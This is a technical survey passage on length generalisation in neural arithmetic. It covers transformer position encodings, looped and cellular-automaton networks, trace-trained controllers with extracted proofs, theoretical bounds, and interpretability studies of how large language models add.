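Index hints put a letter before each digit to mark its position. 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1, and the network can find the digits it needs by matching letters. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) combined hints with reversed digits and a flexible relative encoding called FIRE. They also randomised the position numbers, drawing them in increasing order from a range wide enough for the test, so that training included the larger position numbers. Without hints, every encoding they tried failed on longer numbers. When networks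 trained on 10-digit numbers made mistakes on 11-digit ones, they had often used a digit next to the correct one in the sum.

Hints double the length of the text. Abacus embeddings, described in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), put the same information into the position vectors instead, by restarting the count of positions at each number. With the units digit first, all units digits share one vector, all tens digits share another, and so on. During training, the count starts from a random value between 1 and 100, so 20-digit numbers train the vectors for positions up to about 120. The network cannot handle positions beyond the last trained vector, but a wider range of starting values raises that limit.

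Position coupling, which Cho and colleagues developed independently, is nearly the same method. Digits with the same place value share a position number, and the numbering again starts at a random value in training. Cho and colleagues prove that, with this method, a one-layer transformer can add numbers whose length grows exponentially with the size of its internal vectors. In their experiments one layer was enough, and six layers did slightly worse. A larger network can represent everything the smaller one can, so they suspect that training led it to a shortcut that works only at lengths seen in training.

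Sabbaghi and colleagues used relative positions to line up the digits. They padded every number to the same width so that digits with the same place value were always the same distance apart. The network was trained on numbers of up to 5 digits, padded to 50. Its accuracy declined gradually as the numbers grew, then fell abruptly at 50 digits, because the network had come to rely on the padding between the two numbers and none remained at that length.

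A scratchpad is where the network writes intermediate results before its answer. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) used one to add many numbers in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*. For 57 + 48 + 96, the network writes the running totals 0, 57, 105 and 201, with their digits reversed. Each step adds only two numbers, however long the list is. Each digit has two position numbers, one for its place value and one for the number in the list it belongs to. With the same scratchpad but other position encodings, the networks failed completely at adding 13 numbers of 13 digits each.

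These methods date from 2023 and 2024, and the table gives the addition results their inventors reported at the time. The scratchpad figures are for lists of up to 10 numbers in training and 30 in the test.

| Method | Source | Digits in training | Digits in test | Ratio | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative positions | Jelassi (2023) | 5 | 15 | 3 | – |
| Relative positions with padding | Sabbaghi and colleagues | 5 | just under 50 | nearly 10 | Declines gradually with length |
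| Reversed digits, index hints, random positions | Zhou and colleagues | 40 | 100 | 2.5 | Above 98% in the best of 10 runs |
| Abacus embeddings | McLeish and colleagues | 20 | 100–120 | 5–6 | Up to 99% at 100 digits, average of 3 runs |
| Position coupling | Cho and colleagues | 10 | 70 | 7 | Median above 95% |
| Position coupling | Cho and colleagues | 30 | 200 | 6.7 | Median above 95% |
| Scratchpad with position coupling | Cho and colleagues | 10 | 30 | 3 | Median at least 90% |

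For transformers trained only on problems and their answers, the best ratio of test length to training length still appears to be about 7 if at least 95 per cent of answers must be completely right. It is nearly 10 if a gradual loss of accuracy is acceptable. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) gives the usual range as 2 to 3, with high but imperfect accuracy, but Abacus embeddings and position coupling exceed that range. Networks with an external memory can handle much longer numbers. Those in *Differentiable Exact Learning* generalise from 3 digits to 5,000, but their training data include every step of the calculation.

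Long examples also helped produce the ratios of 7 and nearly 10. Cho and colleagues chose the best version of each network by its loss on 200-digit sums, and Sabbaghi and colleagues used a small set of longer sums for the same purpose. Neither group trained on these sums, but their method is somewhat similar to that of Aguilar and colleagues, who chose an encoding using a strip of data just outside the training range.

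Position coupling also has a maximum length, which the designer sets before training. In these experiments it was 200 digits, so the ratio of 6.7 might have been higher with a larger maximum, but there would still be a limit on the size of the numbers the network could accept.

### Reducing the structure that people supply

Index hints, Abacus embeddings and position coupling all mark for the network which digits belong together. This supports Rocha and colleagues' view that the successful fixes depend on structure that a person builds in. More recent methods leave the network to learn more of this structure in training.

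In *Position as Probability* (Lee, 2025), a transformer learns how to move through the positions as it writes. At each step it updates a set of probabilities for its current position, which replace fixed position numbers. After training on 10-digit addition and multiplication with written intermediate steps, it solved problems with more than 30 digits without hints. An answer counted as correct only if every intermediate step was right.

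Another method keeps the ordinary transformer and extends the training data. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), the network first learns from 2 million sums of numbers with up to 16 digits, with the digits written in reverse order. It then answers 50,000 sums with 17-digit numbers and trains on its own answers, and each later round adds one more digit. It reaches nearly perfect accuracy up to 100 digits without being given any correct answers after the first stage.

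The ratio is about 6 when measured against the answers that people supplied, but the network never has to extrapolate by more than one digit at a time. It trains on its mistakes from one round in the next, so the method only works if the network starts out almost always right one digit beyond its range. The method comes closer than the position encodings to what the optimists need, because nobody tells the network how to align the digits. However, nearly perfect accuracy up to 100 digits still falls short of an exact rule.

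*Extrapolation by Association* (2025) studies whether a network trained on short sums can add longer numbers if it is also trained on longer examples of a related task, such as marking where carries occur. Nevermann and Gros tried a similar approach with two copying tasks and had mixed results. With RoPE, adding the second task mostly made the network worse at unfamiliar distances.

### Multiplication

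Multiplication is harder to extend than addition because longer numbers require more work in each column. To multiply two n-digit numbers by hand, we have to sum as many as n single-digit products in the middle columns, plus the carry. If one number always has three digits, no column has more than three products, which makes the task more like addition.

Early results on multiplication extended the length of only one of the two numbers. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi found that relative position encodings failed to extend multiplication to longer numbers. Adding 10 to 50 long examples to the training set, which the paper calls priming, let networks trained on 5-digit by 3-digit problems solve 35-digit by 3-digit ones. Priming needs few long examples, but the networks are no longer extrapolating to unseen lengths. Sabbaghi and colleagues used no long training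 examples. They gave all the digits of a number the same position encoding, in addition to the relative one, and a network trained to multiply 3-digit numbers by 5-digit ones could then multiply them by 20-digit ones.

Abacus embeddings gave nearly perfect accuracy in multiplying numbers of up to 15 digits, but the training data already included that length. Cho and colleagues tested multiplication with both numbers longer than any in training, using a scratchpad and three position numbers for each digit. They trained on numbers of up to 10 digits and tested on products of up to a 20-digit and a 15-digit number. The median accuracy was at least 78.55 per cent across this range, well below what the same group achieved for addition.

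### How much the outcome depends on chance

Networks with the same design and training data can differ greatly in accuracy on numbers longer than those in training. Zhou and colleagues trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights. All ten had training losses close to zero and were perfect on familiar lengths. According to McLeish and colleagues, the best of them was nearly perfect at 100 digits, while the worst scored zero at 90. Changing the order of the training examples also made a large difference, and the accuracy of a single network rose and fell during training.

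Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied this variation with hundreds of random seeds. They used reversed answers and index hints, trained on numbers of up to 35 digits, and tested on 40-digit numbers. At many network sizes the results fell into two groups, one with high accuracy and one with low. Both groups remained when the team replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them.

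Networks with a single layer never generalised to 40 digits, although they made no errors at the lengths they were trained on. Some runs with three layers suddenly succeeded, and the share that succeeded rose gradually as the networks grew. Someone who trained only one network of each size could easily mistake a lucky run for a new ability that appears at a particular size.

The figure of 2.5 for Zhou and colleagues in the table is not directly comparable with the figures for position coupling, because it comes from the best of ten runs and they come from the median of eight. The best run shows that training can find suitable weights, but the median is a better guide to how often it does.

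### Which parts of addition fail

Accuracy alone does not show why a network fails. In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) looked for the causes one at a time in very small transformers that predict the next character. The transformers were trained on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. These sums include every combination of two digits with or without an incoming carry, so a network that fails on 3-digit numbers cannot be missing a rule for adding a single column.

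The networks first failed when the layout of the sums changed. They answered 92 per cent of sums correctly in the form 49+07=056, but only 0.08 per cent when the same sums had extra zeros, as in 049+007=0056. Simplified versions of position coupling and similar encodings did not help. Training on both layouts raised accuracy on the longer one to 44 per cent but lowered it on the original to 59 per cent. Position coupling probably worked better for Cho and colleagues because their training data included numbers of many lengths, whereas Shintani's encodings were tested after training on only one length.

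The next problem was the hundreds digit. In a sum of two 2-digit numbers, this digit is 1 if the tens column produces a carry and 0 otherwise. The networks learned to treat it as a signal for a carry, and they got fewer than 1 per cent of sums involving 3-digit numbers right. Training on examples aimed at this mistake raised accuracy to between 2.5 and 4.5 per cent, while an equal amount of repeated training data had almost no effect.

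After further training on carries, the networks often got the upper digits right but the lower ones wrong. Shintani compared several sets of extra examples. Networks trained on the best set, which presented the lower digits together with the correct upper digits, reached between 54 and 70 per cent accuracy on three groups of 3-digit sums, compared with 31 to 42 per cent for a control set of the same size.

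Most of the remaining errors were in the tens digit alone. In a larger network with two layers, one more set of targeted examples raised accuracy on the hardest group from 66 to 82 per cent. Even after a person had diagnosed each fault and chosen examples to correct it, the network still made errors on numbers only one digit longer than those it was first trained on. These networks are tiny, and larger ones may fail differently, but the experiment shows that a network can learn the rule for every column and still add incorrectly.

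### How long the training examples must be

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, ask how long the training strings must be before a perfect learner can be certain of the rule. The learner knows the right answer for every string up to some length and an upper limit on the size of the rule. It can identify the rule if any two different rules within this limit give different answers for at least one string of that length or less.

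The rules are programs in C-RASP, a small language for counting symbols and comparing the counts. C-RASP can express the same computations as one class of transformers. Yang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient training length from the size limit, even for transformers with two layers. The required length grows faster than any function a computer could calculate.

The proof uses equations between polynomials whose solutions must be whole numbers. For any such equation, there is a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the counts of its symbols solve the equation. This program disagrees with one that rejects every string only if the equation has a solution. If we could calculate a string length sufficient to reveal any disagreement, we could find out whether any equation has a solution by trying every string up to that length. Mathematicians have proved that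 no algorithm can do this for all such equations.

This worst-case result does not imply that addition needs impossibly long examples. Finite bounds exist under stronger assumptions. If every number inside the transformer has fixed precision, as on a real computer, strings whose length is exponential in the size of the rule are always enough, and some rules need strings that long. According to Yang and colleagues, *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) also gives bounds for modified transformers with one or two layers.

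The learner in these theorems sees every string up to the chosen length, which is rarely possible in practice. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, instead consider a random sample, for transformers with fixed precision and no position encoding. The comparison between any two of these transformers behaves like a machine with a finite number of states that never returns to a state it has left, so it can change state only a limited number of times, C. If the two transformers ever disagree, they disagree on some string of at most C symbols.

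A random string is informative only if it makes this machine move at least C times. In the worst case, each new symbol moves the machine with probability 1/s, where s is the number of different symbols. Henry and colleagues' upper bound on the error is inversely proportional to the product of the number of training strings and the probability of at least C moves in K symbols, where K is the maximum training length.

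Suppose s and C are both 10. The probability of ten moves is one in ten billion for strings of 10 symbols and about 0.55 for strings of 100. Making the strings ten times longer therefore improves the guarantee as much as using more than five billion times as many strings. Going from 100 to 200 symbols less than doubles the probability, so at that point adding strings helps more than lengthening them.

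Experiments on addition roughly fit this pattern. Yang and colleagues cite Nogueira and others (2021), whose models, with 50 million to 3 billion parameters, could not add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit ones. Models trained on 30-digit numbers generalised somewhat to 60 digits, but adding examples beyond a certain number made little difference.

However, the finite bounds for fixed precision do not cover column-by-column addition. As we add two numbers from right to left, the carry can switch on and off repeatedly, depending on the digits. A machine that can never return to an earlier state cannot track the carry for numbers of every length.

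## Experiments with networks that repeat one step

A machine needs only two states to follow a carry that can switch on and off any number of times, as long as it can return to each state. Suppose the machine reads two binary numbers column by column from the right, and its state is the carry, c, which is 0 or 1. If the digits in the current column are p and q, the machine computes s = p + q + c. It writes 1 if s is odd and 0 if s is even, and the new carry is 1 if s is at least 2.

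To add 3 and 1, which are 11 and 01 in binary, the machine starts with c = 0. The right-hand column gives s = 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, so the machine writes 0 and moves to the state c = 1. The next column gives s = 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, so it writes 0 again and stays in that state. No columns are left, so it writes the carry, 1, which gives 100, or 4. The same rules work for longer numbers, which take more steps.

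A small feed-forward network can compute this step exactly. The new carry is ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(s − 2), and the digit to write is ReLU(s) minus twice the new carry. There are only eight combinations of p, q and c, so a training set can include all of them.

A network that repeats a step in this way is not feed-forward, because the number of steps grows with the input. The impossibility proofs for a single pass therefore do not apply to it, and Bournez and colleagues' construction shows that a repeated ReLU network can carry out any computation. But the repeated step is often itself a feed-forward network, and its inputs can stay within the training range however long the numbers become.

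Rounding the carry to 0 or 1 after every step keeps small errors from building up, as in Back de Luca and colleagues' method.

### The Neural GPU

The best-known early network of this kind is the Neural GPU, which Kaiser and Sutskever introduced in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015). It applies the same few convolutional layers repeatedly to the whole input. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016) explains that an input of length n passes through these layers n times. Computation therefore grows faster than input length, as it must for long multiplication.

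Kaiser and Sutskever trained the network only on problems and their answers, using binary numbers of up to 20 bits. In tests on random numbers, it made no errors in addition or multiplication at 2,000 bits, 100 times the training length. An LSTM with attention scored 0 per cent on both and could not fit the training examples for multiplication.

*Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning* (Freivalds and Liepins, 2017) describes the original Neural GPU as fragile because only a tiny fraction of trained models generalised well. With the paper's changes to the architecture, all trained models had less than 1 per cent error on inputs 100 times longer than those in training. The changed network also learned decimal multiplication, with each decimal digit written in binary.

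The original tests also missed a more serious weakness. *Differentiable Exact Learning* reports that later work found the Neural GPU failed on long carries and on symmetric inputs, such as numbers made of one repeated digit. When the test includes repeated digits, the length the network handles reliably falls from 2,000 bits to at most 20 for addition and 8 for multiplication.

Random sums rarely expose this weakness, because long chains of carries are rare in binary too. Only about one in 2,000 random sums of 2,000-bit numbers contains a carry that passes through 20 columns in a row.

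### Matching the memory to the task

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang and colleagues trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks to test which architectures generalise to longer inputs. The Chomsky hierarchy sorts tasks by the memory they need. The simplest tasks need only a fixed number of states. Others need a stack, which gives access only to the symbol added most recently, or a tape, on which a machine can move back and forth.

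A network's architecture largely predicted which tasks it could generalise on. Recurrent networks with an added stack or tape could solve tasks higher in the Chomsky hierarchy. For some architectures without such a memory, more training data did not help on these tasks, even when the network was large enough to fit it perfectly. Delétang and colleagues suggest that this may set hard limits on what scaling can achieve.

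Addition's level in the hierarchy depends on how the numbers arrive. The two-state machine needs both digits of a column at the same time. If the first number arrives in full before the second, the machine has to store it, and no fixed number of states is enough to store arbitrarily long numbers.

### Looped transformers

A looped transformer repeats a whole block of transformer layers. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, use a block of three layers with no position encoding. It computes

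H(t) = Block(H(t − 1) + H(0)),

where H(0) represents the input and H(t) is the result after t loops. Adding H(0) each time keeps the original problem available to the network. Earlier work by Fan and others had shown that such networks can generalise well to longer sums, and Kuo and colleagues tested how reliably they do so.

For each method, 32 networks were trained on binary sums of fewer than 20 digits, then tested on sums of 20 to 60 digits. The methods differ in how they set the number of loops the network runs before it answers. One always uses 20 loops, and another uses n, the number of digits. A third uses a random number within 5 of n during training. In the fourth, the network learns when to stop, and training rewards stopping points where the loss is low.

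The table gives the average percentage of these longer sums that the networks got completely right. The "best loop count" column uses the correct answer to choose when to stop, so it is an upper limit that no user could reach in practice. The spread is the standard deviation of that column's figures across runs, in percentage points.

| Loops in training | Accuracy at the best loop count | Accuracy with the method's own stopping rule | Spread between runs |
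|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 7.4 |
| n | 22.1 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| n, varied by up to 5 | 30.9 | 29.6 | 5.9 |
| Learned | 45.0 | 39.2 | 2.7 |

When training always stops after exactly n loops, the network only has to be right after loop n, and its answer may be wrong one loop earlier or later. Random stopping requires the answer to be right over several neighbouring loops, which explains why the method's own stopping rule then does almost as well as the best loop count.

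A stable answer can still be wrong. On string copying, learned stopping again had the smallest spread, but its accuracy at the best loop count was only 43.2 per cent, compared with 68.7 per cent for n loops. Even on addition, where learned stopping did best, average accuracy stayed above 90 per cent only up to 30 digits, about 1.5 times the training length, compared with 7 times for transformers with position coupling.

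### Local update rules

In a transformer block, every position can attend to every other, so the result of a step can depend on the length of the input. Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, prevents this with a neural cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold a symbol and update it based only on their neighbours. One small convolutional network computes all the updates. After each step, the program replaces the network's outputs with definite symbols, and it stops when no cell changes.

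The network for binary addition has 99 parameters and trained for 24 seconds on 16-bit sums. It made no errors in tests on numbers of up to a million bits. A random million-bit sum took only 22 steps, because carries move at the same time and few go far. Adding 1 to a number made of a million ones took 1,000,001 steps, because the carry had to cross every column.

However, Wei trained the network on random states of the row, each paired with the correct next state of every cell, computed from the known rule, rather than on sums and their answers. The network therefore had to learn a small finite table, and once every entry is right, the answers are right at every length. Wei acknowledges that discovering a rule from data is harder.

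*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) applies the same method to multiplication. The cells form a grid that initially holds the product of each digit of one number with each digit of the other. At each step, the values outside the first column move one row down and one column to the left. Each cell in the first column keeps 1 if its value is odd and 0 if it is even, and passes half of the rest to the cell below as a carry.

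For 3 × 3, all four products are 1. The first column, starting from the lowest place, is 1, 1, 0, 0. One step moves the other two products into the column, which becomes 1, 2, 1, 0. The 2 produces a carry, which gives 1, 0, 2, 0, and another carry gives 1, 0, 0, 1, which is 9 in binary.

No cell holds more than 3, because at most 1 stays in place, 1 arrives as a carry and 1 moves in from the next column. This limit applies however large the numbers being multiplied are. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, a network with 321 trainable parameters made no errors on random pairs of up to 4,096 bits.

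Repetition alone does not explain this success. Wei trained five other networks, including transformers and the recurrent network Mamba, in the same way on the same grid. All five learned the single step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids. Wei attributes the transformers' failure to attention, whose weights change with the size of the grid.

Wei concludes that multiplication only appeared difficult because of the wrong layout and architecture. That is fair as a description of the individual steps, but much of the multiplication is already done when the layout is prepared. A program computes all the single-digit products and puts them in the right cells beforehand. Each cell also comes with cos(πv), which is 1 if the cell's value v is even and −1 if it is odd. The network only has to learn how values move and how carries form.

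### A controller on an unbounded grid

In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion use a small controller that moves over an unbounded grid. At each step the controller reads the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol there, and moves to a neighbouring cell or stops. The grid can hold as many digits as the problem needs, so the controller's memory can stay small.

This memory is a list of numbers, h. When the controller reads the symbol x, it updates the list by

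h(t) = A[x] h(t − 1),

where A[x] is a table of weights specific to that symbol. Two further tables for each symbol turn h(t − 1) into a score for every symbol the controller could write and every move it could make, and the controller takes the options with the highest scores. There is no activation function. For binary addition, h contains 11 numbers and the controller has 891 weights.

The training data are traces of programs that people wrote by hand. At every step, a trace records what the program reads, what it writes and where it moves, but not its internal state. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* compares this with students watching a teacher at a blackboard, who can see the writing but not the teacher's thoughts.

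The addition program takes the last digit of the second number, erases it, moves to the matching place in the first number, and adds it there. It then returns for the next digit. During the move to the first number, the digit is not written anywhere on the grid, so the controller has to learn to remember it, although nothing in the traces shows that a digit is being stored.

Papazov and colleagues set a maximum length for their tests and trained nine controllers for each task, with different training lengths and learning-rate schedules. At the maximum length, they tested the controllers on ten random pairs of numbers and every pair of numbers made of a single repeated digit. A controller passed only if every symbol and every move was correct.

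| Task | Training traces | Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers in the test | Controllers that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 3 of 9 |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 2 of 9 |

The successful controllers made no errors in the 50,070,010 steps needed to add two 5,000-digit binary numbers made entirely of ones. The four controllers that failed at binary addition also got every random 5,000-digit sum right, and their errors appeared only with repeated digits. Two standard types of recurrent network also reached the limits for binary addition and multiplication, so the method does not depend on this particular controller.

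A learner can reproduce the traces without finding the right rule. To show this, Papazov and colleagues built a false adder that counts the digits of the first number and stops if it reaches a fourth. It produces the correct trace for all 196 pairs of binary numbers with up to three digits, but it stops on 1111 + 1 without solving the problem. The false adder needs 14 states, only three more than the correct program.

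In another version of the controller, h is a list of probabilities. Papazov and colleagues trained six of these controllers, giving h two or three times as many numbers as the correct program has states. That is enough to represent the false adder, but five of the six passed the test at 5,000 digits. Gradient descent seems to have a useful inductive bias here, although nobody has explained where it comes from.

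The same method works for a program that runs other programs written on the grid. A controller trained on 75 traces of five simple programs, with inputs of at most five symbols, learned to run all five on inputs of 500 symbols. It also ran five programs that were not in its training data.

### From a trained controller to a proof

Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can take any two controllers and calculate an input length such that, if the controllers agree on all inputs up to that length, they must agree on all inputs. Yang and colleagues proved a similar result for transformers. A proof that a controller is always right therefore has to use the structure of that particular controller. On a real computer the binary adder has finitely many states, but its 11 hidden numbers have 32 bits each, which allows about 10¹⁰⁶ combinations.

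Papazov and colleagues therefore extract a much smaller machine. They run the trained controller on sample problems, record h at every step, and group the values that lie within a small distance of each other. Each group becomes a state. If one state would have to act in two ways on reading the same symbol, the distance is too large, so the procedure halves it and starts again. If a state and a symbol lead to several groups, the procedure merges those groups. For binary addition, 100 sample sums produced a machine with 22 states.

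Extraction is simpler for the version that uses probabilities. Further training adds a penalty of

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

for each set of probabilities. The penalty is zero only if one of the probabilities is 1, so it pushes the controller towards definite choices. Taking the most probable option everywhere then gives a machine with 17 states for binary addition. This version has a limitation, since Papazov and colleagues could not get it to fit even small training sets for decimal arithmetic.

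They proved that the extracted machines do exactly what the hand-written programs do on every valid input. The proof for binary addition divides the program's work into 27 phases, such as walking left with a 1 in memory, and shows that these phases cover sums of any length. For the 22-state machine, 50 checks then confirm that it writes and moves as the program does in every phase and always enters the right next phase, so by induction the two never differ.

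There are eight such proofs, covering binary and decimal addition and multiplication as well as the program that runs other programs. The AI model GPT-6 Astra produced them, and a computer program verifies the finite checks.

For the neural controllers themselves, the proofs depend on an extra assumption. If the machine comes from grouping the values of h, the assumption is that no further run, however long, would ever change the extracted machine. If it comes from probabilities, the assumption is that h always stays close to a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Let ε be the largest distance from such a list, ρ the largest rounding error in a score, and μ the smallest lead that the right action has over any other. The controller then always acts correctly if

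ε + 2ρ < μ.

The evidence for these assumptions is good but limited. For binary addition, the extracted machine did not change after the fourth of the 100 sample sums. But even tiny effects matter over very long runs. If an unwanted part of h grew by one part in a million at each step relative to the rest, it would be about 5 × 10²¹ times as large after 50 million steps. This gradual growth cannot happen in the extracted machine, because its states are discrete.

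Papazov and colleagues regard training followed by extraction as exact learning. This seems reasonable, because the extraction follows a fixed procedure and never uses the internal states of the hand-written program. It seems less reasonable for decimal multiplication, because they chose 1,645 of the 2,000 sample problems to cover the steps of the known procedure.

### How much the traces give away

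One objection to using traces is that they reveal much of the answer. Producing them requires a correct program, and they show every digit that the program writes. Papazov and colleagues reply that some help of this kind is unavoidable in general, because of a theorem Gold proved in 1967.

Gold considered a learner that receives input-output examples of a function one at a time and guesses a program for the function after each one. The learner succeeds if it eventually guesses a correct program and never changes it. Gold proved that no algorithm can succeed for every computable function.

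One way to prove this is to construct a function that a given learner cannot learn. The function outputs 0 for each input in turn until the learner's current guess predicts 0 for the next input, and then it outputs 1 for that input. The learner must eventually predict another 0, because the function might continue with zeros forever. Repeating this process makes the learner's guesses wrong infinitely often. The function is still computable, since a program can run the learner and use its guesses to choose each output.

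A learner that sees only inputs and outputs cannot always rule out a candidate program, because the candidate may run forever without giving an answer. A trace also shows the true program's steps, so the learner can compare the two programs one step at a time. In earlier work, Papazov and Flammarion proved that a learner can therefore identify any computable function from traces, although some programs require impractically many or very long traces.

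However, Gold's theorem concerns learners that must be able to learn every computable function. A learner that considers only a suitable smaller class can succeed from inputs and outputs alone, so the theorem does not show that learning addition requires traces. Papazov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not rule out learning a particular arithmetic procedure without them.

*Differentiable Exact Learning* describes work from 2017 by Cai and others, whose network also learned exact decimal addition from traces. It trained on 200 traces of numbers with at most three digits but could add 5,000-digit numbers, and the researchers proved it correct for all inputs. Their traces also showed when each part of the program called another part and when that part finished. The newer controllers learn without this information, and they also learn to multiply.

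*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2027) gives the best evidence that traces are not essential for addition. Its network learns from problems and answers alone, but it has an unusual memory made of counters that run in cycles. The controller can move a counter forwards or backwards but cannot read its value. It can only look up what it recorded the last time a counter was at its current value, or at a value slightly before or after it.

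To reverse a string, for example, the controller moves a counter forward with each symbol it reads and back with each symbol it writes. At every step it looks up the record for the counter's current value. Longer strings produce larger counter values, but the controller doesn't receive these values as input, so its inputs remain similar to those in training. A lookup can retrieve a record from any distance back in a single step, which suggests that the strict locality of Wei's networks is helpful but not necessary.

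He and Wu trained this network on the 15 tasks of Delétang and colleagues, using strings of up to 40 symbols, and tested it on strings of up to 500. It averaged at least 99 per cent accuracy on binary addition, a level that none of the LSTMs or transformers trained for comparison reached. Across all the tasks, 30 of the network's runs fitted the training data, and 27 of those also generalised to longer strings. Nineteen transformer runs fitted the training data, but none of them generalised.

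After training on sums of up to ten symbols, the network had learned a rule that worked on those sums but produced errors on longer ones, most often in the higher digits. Networks trained on sums of up to twenty symbols got between 99.2 and 100 per cent of 100-bit sums completely right, but most of them still made some errors, so the rule they had learned was not exact.

The network of He and Wu learns without traces, but the design of its memory provides much of the structure that traces would otherwise supply. It did not learn multiplication, and no run fitted even the training examples. Their tests require the network to produce the answer as it reads the input, which makes multiplication impossible for this kind of machine. The Neural GPU did learn to multiply from answers alone, but it failed on numbers with repeated digits. The controllers that multiplied such numbers correctly at 1,000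 digits had learned from traces.

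## Observations of arithmetic inside large language models

A general language model has no memory designed for arithmetic, but it learns to add while learning to predict the next piece of text. If ordinary training can produce an exact rule without a designer's help, as the optimists expect, these models are a natural place to look for one.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or short runs of digits. Llama 3.1, for example, has a single token for each number from 0 to 999. For each token, the model keeps a list of several thousand numbers called the hidden state. Every layer adds to the numbers in this list, first through attention and then through a feed-forward network. A forward pass is one run through all the layers and produces one new token.

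Researchers find out which parts of a model do the arithmetic by altering its internal activity as it runs. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used a method called activation patching. They ran models on a problem such as 21 + 17 and recorded the activity of each part, then ran 226 − 68 and overwrote one part's activity with the recorded values. If the probability of 158 falls or that of 38 rises, that part matters to the calculation. A simpler method, ablation, replaces a part's activity with zero or with its average.

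### Many partial rules

Nikankin and colleagues studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, for which they kept all numbers and answers between 0 and 1,000. A few attention heads copy the two numbers to the last position, where the feed-forward networks in the second half of the model produce the answer. About 200 feed-forward units per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for each operation.

Most of these units follow simple rules. One is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the tokens in that range. Another type responds when the first number is even. For 226 − 68, several such units each add a little to the score of 158, until it is the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics, and they assigned 91 per cent of the most important units to a recognisable type of rule. When they switched off all the units of one type, accuracy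 on the problems that the rule covers fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points.

Some of these rules would work for larger numbers, since an even number minus an even number is always even. But a rule for results between 150 and 180 does not apply to a result of 150,000, and covering results that large would take more units. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models with a separate token for each digit may work differently.

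### Numbers as positions on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked at how the hidden state represents a number. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama3.1-8B 98.0 per cent. In all three, the hidden state for a number a contains a part that grows in a straight line with a, together with the pairs

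(cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each pair is a point on a circle, as in the input encoding that Aguilar and colleagues designed by hand, but here training produced the encoding. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 6, 16 and 26 share a point, so a number's position gives its last digit.

Adding two numbers then means adding two angles. Goodfire's *A geometric calculator* works through 6 + 8. On the circle with period 5, the numbers are at 1 and 3, which gives 4. On the circle with period 10, they are at 6 and 8, which also gives 4, because 14 is four steps past a full turn. Circles with longer periods distinguish 14 from 4, 24 and other numbers ending in 4.

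To check that GPT-J uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the hidden state for the first number with their fitted formula. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real hidden state and 3.09 for a fitted polynomial. They could not find out how the model combines the two angles. They suspect an identity such as

cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b),

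which requires multiplication. The proof that ordinary feed-forward networks cannot multiply all numbers is no obstacle here, because sines and cosines always lie between −1 and 1.

The periods limit the range. All four circles return to their starting point after 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on each, and only the straight-line part distinguishes them. Adding a circle with period 1,000 would extend the range tenfold, but with any fixed set of whole-number periods the positions eventually repeat. In GPT-J, even the straight-line part breaks off at 100, because the hidden states change abruptly there.

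Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B which month comes six months after August. The model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When they moved the intermediate result into an ordinary addition problem, the probability of 14 rose as expected, but the probability of 114 also rose and was sometimes higher. They suggest that the model leaves out the hundreds because calculating months never requires them.

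The same experiments show generalisation across kinds of quantity, which is unrelated to size. A group of 28 units in one layer adds months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers, with separate clusters of units for different periods. For month questions that the model got wrong, Feucht and colleagues found the correct intermediate sum in 63 per cent of their interventions, which suggests that many of the errors arose when the model converted the sum to a month.

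### Rough size and last digit in parallel

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. They built a more readable substitute for the model's feed-forward networks and followed how its parts influence one another. One path estimates the answer at about 92. Another works only with the last digits, using the stored fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

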